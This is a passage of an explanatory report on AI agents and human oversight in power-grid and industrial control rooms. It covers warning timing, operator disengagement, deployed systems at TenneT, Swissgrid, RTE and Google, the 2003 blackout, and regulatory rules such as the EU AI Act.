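With AI support, the average time in the first scenario fell by 80 seconds, but the times varied more. On the same assumption, the slowest one in 20 would still have needed about nine minutes, so a large improvement in the average can leave the slow cases that cause accidents almost unchanged.

How early a warning must come depends on the remedy as well as the operator. Mussi and colleagues define the *Last Time To Decide* as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. A useful warning must come before then, early enough for the operator to understand the problem and choose an action. If a line will fail at 18:00 and the operator needs 15 minutes to think, a warning at 17:40 is early enough for a switching action that takes five minutes to arrange, but a generator that takes 30 minutes to start requires a warning by 17:15. The ideal warning in the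 competition would arrive at 17:25, too late for the generator.

A fixed ideal of 35 minutes therefore suits only some remedies. The upper limit of one hour is also questionable. TenneT's operators use GridOptions to study the next day's congestion, so a warning several hours ahead can help them if it is reliable enough.

An operator who has lost track of the grid needs extra time to catch up, and even more if the agent has rearranged several substations. How much warning the operator needs therefore depends partly on what the agent did beforehand. An agent that keeps the grid close to its usual layout and reports its actions as it takes them could give a shorter warning with the same effect.

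### Attention doesn't recover at a fixed rate

In the 2021 competition, each alarm uses a fixed amount of the attention budget, which recovers at a fixed rate, but the plant experiment suggests that the attention an alarm takes varies. The filter made little difference in the two quiet scenarios but a clear one in the flood, so an extra message probably takes more of an operator's attention when many others are arriving. The budget counts only the agent's own alarms, so it deducts the same amount for an alarm on a calm night as for one during a storm, when the control room is already full of other alarms.

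A better budget might depend on the operator's workload, estimated from data in the control room. Amazu and colleagues describe a study by Braarud, in a facility similar to a control room, in which programs classified operators' workload from data such as the number of alarms and how much the operators used the system. The best programs were right 61% of the time for crews and about 72% for single operators. An agent that stayed silent whenever such a program classified the operator as busy would therefore sometimes hold back a warning that the operator could have handled.

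Researchers could test the budget's assumptions by giving grid operators in a simulator four alarms, either within an hour or spread over two days, and measuring how quickly and how well they respond to the last one. Varying the share of false alarms would show how much compliance depends on it. Viebahn and colleagues worked with grid operators but did not test repeated warnings.

### When warnings relieve operators and when they make disengagement worse

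The main argument for active warnings is that they free the operator from constant watching, but an operator who expects a warning may stop watching altogether. Mussi and colleagues write that current AI tools often add to monotonous monitoring and so reduce people's engagement. Results from partly automated cars are mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, but also studies in which their workload was about the same as in manual driving.

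Both sides can be right, depending on how many failures the agent misses. Suppose an operator who watches constantly notices half of all coming failures in time, while one who relies on warnings notices only 5% of the failures that the agent misses. If the agent warns of a share *d* of failures, and the operator acts on every warning, the relying operator is in time for

d + 0.05 × (1 − d).

This comes to 81% when d is 80%, far better than watching, but only 43% when d is 40%, which is worse than having no warnings. The break-even value of d is about 47%. These values are invented, but the two best agents of 2021 gave valid warnings before only 63% and 50% of their failures. At those rates, whether the warnings help could depend on the operator's habits.

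The break-even point falls if the operator stays partly involved. If the relying operator still noticed 30% of the missed failures, warnings would be worth having once d reached about 29%. An approval step might keep the operator involved, as the experiment with pilots suggests, and so might an agent that explains its routine actions. Warnings are most likely to make things worse when the agent does everything itself and rarely fails.

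Operators also need practice, because even a perfect warning can't help someone who no longer knows the remedy. Marot and colleagues want regular training and manual problem-solving for this reason. The advice from the plant experiment is similar. An operator following it would work out the switching by hand on a quiet afternoon, compare it with the agent's proposal, and rely on the agent only in the evening peak. The experiment covered three short scenarios, so it can't show whether this routine would preserve an operator's skill over years.

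## Deployed systems, incident records and the rules on human oversight

Grid companies use some AI in their control rooms, but little of it resembles the agents in the competitions, which monitored a whole grid and reconfigured it on their own. The best-documented tool for changing a grid's layout only gives advice. Programs that act without approval do narrower tasks, such as buying balancing energy or limiting the output of wind and solar farms. Most of the public information about these programs comes from the companies that own them.

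### Advice at TenneT, automatic action at Swissgrid

TenneT's GridOptions tool advises operators but never acts on the grid itself. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, reports that it covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. In the evening, operators use it to compare plans for the next day, each of which sets the grid's layout at every time step. A table shows the highest line loading at each step, both with every line in service and after the worst single failure. Cells turn yellow or red when a loading passes a warning threshold.

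The program can generate 20 to 30 plans a day, but calculating them took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans every evening. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which it planned to revise with the operators about once a month. Simple plans from the program often reduced the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

The published design includes no confidence figure. A red cell shows that a plan fails under the forecast, but a plan without red cells can still fail if the forecast is wrong. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contain errors and suggest rechecking plans against measurements from the real grid.

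*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a design, still a prototype, in which the program keeps recalculating the operator's adopted plan with new forecasts and alerts the operator when the plan no longer holds. The tool in service only gives advice to the operator, who can't ask it to refine a plan.

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, lets a program activate *control energy* on its own. Suppliers offer this energy at a price, and Swissgrid uses it to correct differences between generation and consumption. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article on Swissgrid's website (Swissgrid, 2026), the program predicts the imbalance, then picks and activates the cheapest offers. The program went into service between January and May 2025, and operators regularly check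 the results.

Steiner gives no figures for savings, errors or staff interventions, and does not explain what the program does when its prediction is uncertain. Mistakes are probably less serious in balancing than in switching lines, because a small one soon shows up in the measurements and the next activation can correct it. A large mistake would still be dangerous.

The Swiss program began as an advisory tool that operators hardly used, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help operate it until the automatic version was ready. An approval step can therefore fail because operators are too busy to carry it out.

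### France, North America and China

RTE also has controllers that act without approval, but they aren't learned agents. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes controllers that each cover about ten substations. They act within seconds, whereas protection equipment reacts in milliseconds and the control room plans minutes to days ahead. They use *model predictive control*, which calculates the best series of actions over a short period, carries out the first, and recalculates from new measurements. The control room sets the controllers' targets.

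*Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems* (2026) explains that these controllers depend on the existing remote-control network to collect measurements and send orders to reduce generation. It describes simulators built to test whether that network is suitable and whether another design would be more resilient. A confidence estimate for such a controller would have to account for the age of its measurements as well as the quality of its calculations.

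AI that manages operators' attention is still in development at RTE. RTE's *R&D Strategic Roadmap 2025-2028* (2025) plans prototypes and demonstrations of complex alarms with explanations, adapted to the grid of 2030. It also warns that operators who misinterpret new tools could perform worse than before. Bessa planned to run the AINETUS platform on a virtual machine at RTE, which would also be a test. IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025) presents InteractiveAI, an operator assistant developed with RTE and the French railway company SNCF, but does not report any use in service.

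The most useful part of RTE's plan may be a laboratory with the control room's screens and a simulated grid. A "game master" program would create emergencies and measure how well the operator and the tools handle them together. RTE wants the laboratory ready for experiments by 2028. It could be used to measure how often a warned operator saves the grid, which the competitions didn't test.

NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that programs for optimising grid layout are "partially developed and operational" at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. NESO also says the technology is at an early stage and mentions trials alongside deployments, so far fewer than 13 control rooms could be relying on such a tool. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German project that ultimately aims to produce a recommendation tool for a future control room.

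In North America, the news has mostly been about plans. *California is set to become the first US state to manage power outages with AI* (2025) reports that the state's grid operator would test Genie, a language-model program, on outage reports, work that engineers had done by hand. The article announces a pilot, so it can't show how Genie behaves when it is unsure.

A control centre in the Chinese province of Jiangsu installed a learned agent earlier. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the prototype, which exchanged data with the centre's software every five minutes and took less than a second to propose ways to correct voltages and reduce losses. The reported results come from numerical studies on recorded states of the real grid. These are better evidence than tests on an invented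 grid, but they do not show what happened when operators followed the advice.

### How Google's cooling controller handles doubt

Cooling at Google's data centres is the best-documented case of an AI program acting directly on industrial equipment. Fans, pumps and chillers remove the heat that the servers produce. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for this equipment to the staff. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40% in the cooling systems. In 2018, Google let the program apply the settings itself.

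*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. A cloud-based program collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. There are billions of possible actions, and the program estimates how confident it is that each is a good one. It discards those with low confidence and, from the rest, picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use that meets the safety constraints.

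Discarding uncertain actions matters because a system that picks the action with the highest predicted savings tends to pick one whose savings are overestimated. Suppose 1,000 actions would each save 10%, and the predictions are typically off by three percentage points in either direction. The best-looking action will then seem to save almost 20%. If some predictions are much less accurate than others, the system will tend to pick one of those. A confidence filter removes many of these inaccurate predictions, but it can't remove a wrong prediction that was given high confidence.

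The program then checks the chosen action against limits that the operators have set. It sends the action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out. The second check protects the plant if the cloud program has an error or uses outdated limits. But if both checks rely on the same faulty thermometer, both could approve a harmful action.

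While the program is in control, other software monitors the plant for violations of the safety constraints and automatically switches it to a neutral state if it detects one. Staff can also end AI control at any time, and their commands take priority. The plant then returns gradually to the ordinary on-site rules, to avoid abrupt changes in equipment settings. This fallback is much better than a grid's, because conventional automation can keep the cooling running.

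Google's program uses its uncertainty estimates to choose actions rather than to warn anyone. On an unusually hot afternoon, it might discard nearly every option and pick from the few that remain, which could look like normal operation to an observer. The share of discarded actions would be a natural warning signal. Gamble and Gao don't report that share, how often the plant fell back to its neutral state, or how often the staff took over.

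They do report energy savings, which rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, compared with the plants' performance before AI control. Over the same period, the training data grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples. Google had kept the program within a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

Google moved to direct control because operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Swissgrid also removed the approval step, for much the same reason. Neither company has published evidence on how many bad proposals its staff had been catching.

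### Live trials since 2018

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related program outside Google's own data centres. They ran live experiments at two sites with Trane Technologies, a building controls supplier, and the program saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. These savings are well below 30%, but the buildings and baselines were different, so the gap doesn't show that the program had become worse.

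In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues describe a program that controlled air-cooling units in a working data centre and saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy. They report no violations of safety or operating limits in 2,000 hours of experiments.

A record of 2,000 hours without violations is encouraging, but it covers less than three months. If violations occurred at random at a steady rate of about 13 a year, there would still be a one in 20 chance of seeing none in that time. It is also unclear from the record whether the program chose well, its constraints stopped it from choosing badly, or the period contained nothing difficult.

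### Ninety minutes without alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. No AI agent was involved, but the blackout is a clear example of what can happen when a warning system fails silently. The official investigation, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), traced its origins to the utility FirstEnergy in northern Ohio.

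FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that sounded an alarm and showed a message when equipment changed to a problematic state. The software stalled at 14:14, and new alarms stopped appearing on the screens with nothing to indicate that it had failed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operators have had no alarm |
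| 14:41 | The main server that runs the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines trips after touching a tree |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server but do not check with the operators that alarms work |
| 15:32 | The second line trips |
| 15:41 | The third line trips |
| About 15:42 | The operators recognise that their computer system has a serious problem |
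| 16:05 | Another major line trips, and the failures spread beyond control |

The operators worked for almost an hour and a half without knowing that they had no alarms. They had an hour between the first of the three line losses and the start of the uncontrolled cascade, far more than the 35 minutes considered ideal in the 2021 competition. The investigators estimated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of consumption around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have stopped the blackout from spreading. The operators would have had to know that the lines were out of service before taking such a drastic step.

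When an alarm system is silent, the grid may be fine or the alarm system may be broken, and the operators at FirstEnergy had no signal that distinguished the two. An agent that warns of its own failures creates the same ambiguity. If its warning program crashes while its control program keeps running, the operator sees no warnings, just as when the agent has no problem to report.

The warning program can send a message every minute to show that it is running, and a separate program can call the operator if the messages stop. The separate program should also send test cases through the warning program, because the part that detects danger can stall while the routine messages continue.

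The backup server failed because the stalled alarm software moved to it along with everything else.

Data on line loadings would not have helped much either. The three lines were at about 44%, 88% and 93% of their limits when they touched trees that had grown too tall. An agent with the common activation threshold of 95% would have had no reason to act on any of them beforehand. Even a working agent might have failed to warn operators as the danger grew, because it had no data on the trees.

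According to the independent review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority (2024), a British air traffic failure on 28 August 2023 began when software that processes flight plans received one it could not interpret, because two distant waypoints had the same name. The software stopped rather than pass on data that might be wrong. The backup received the same plan and stopped too, all within about 20 seconds.

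This failure was obvious, and it kept the aircraft safe. The system also held about four hours of earlier flight plans, so the staff had some notice. But they could enter plans by hand only much more slowly than the software could, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. By stopping when it was unsure, the software left the staff with more work than they could do in time. Anyone who designs a system to defer to people has to plan for the work it will leave them as well as for the message that announces the handover.

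### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific legal requirements for human oversight. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use.

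The provider must design the system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The supervisors must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The article also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The safe-halt requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act suits Google's cooling system well, but a power grid has no safe state to halt in, so stopping the agent means handing control of the grid to a person or another system. The article sets no minimum notice for this handover.

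The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 through an amending law (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). It did so partly because technical standards that could add test methods and figures were running late.

It is also unclear which control-room tools the Act will cover. Its recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A program that disconnects equipment to prevent damage could fit that description more easily than one that suggests the cheapest grid layout for the next day. Rail and aviation equipment largely falls under separate EU laws for those industries. Swissgrid's program runs in Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

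The European Commission's *Feuille de route stratégique pour la transition numérique et l'IA* (June 2026) is a strategy for digital technology and AI in the energy sector. It is a policy communication, so it creates no binding duties of its own.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies want a person involved in important decisions and a way for the AI to fail without disrupting the plant, and they advise against using language models for safety decisions. The document is guidance, and each company decides what counts as a good enough warning.

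NERC, which writes the reliability standards for the North American grid, discussed AI and machine learning in real-time operations in a nonbinding 2024 white paper. One of its mandatory standards, TOP-010, directly addresses the 2003 failure by requiring grid operators to have a monitor that notifies the control room when the alarm software has failed.

None of these documents sets a measurable standard for an AI agent's warnings or deferrals. A company could comply with all of them without knowing what share of failures its agent warns about, how many of its warnings are needless, or how much time the operator has to respond. Al-Refai and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluations of trust as one of the gaps shared by all four fields they surveyed.

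Regulators can write numbers into such rules. NERC requires transmission operators to make sure that somebody assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. A comparable rule for agents might require a warning before nine out of ten failures in a standard set of simulated emergencies, at least 15 minutes ahead where the emergency allows it. It might also limit the number of needless warnings per shift. The right figures would depend on the grid and its operators. Al-Refai and colleagues propose graded certification like that in aviation, which would let regulators set stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for those that only advise.

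### Why years without an accident prove little

Large failures are so rare that even a long quiet period is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose a control room has one serious incident every ten years on average, then installs a new agent and goes five years without one. That would happen 61% of the time if the agent made no difference, and 37% of the time if it had doubled the rate of incidents.

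It is also difficult to compare how a control room performs with and without an agent. A company usually installs an agent across the whole control room, and the grid, the weather and the staff change in the following years. Cooling is easier to study because a building can switch between two controllers, and differences in energy use appear within weeks. Nobody can compare blackout rates that way, but a company could run the agent in the background for a year without letting it act, then compare its warnings with the problems the operators met.

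The owners of these systems also decide what to publish. Swissgrid describes a successful project, and Google reports savings and safety mechanisms. Both accounts may be accurate and still leave out times when an operator had to take over. Official investigations are more candid, but they normally follow only large failures. When an agent hands over in time and the operator fixes the problem, there is no accident to investigate, so the public record contains the least information about successful handovers.

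A useful field record would list every warning, rejected proposal, takeover and return of control, with the time and outcome, as well as failures that came without a warning. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure, but this would not cover disruptions that an operator prevented by stepping in in time.
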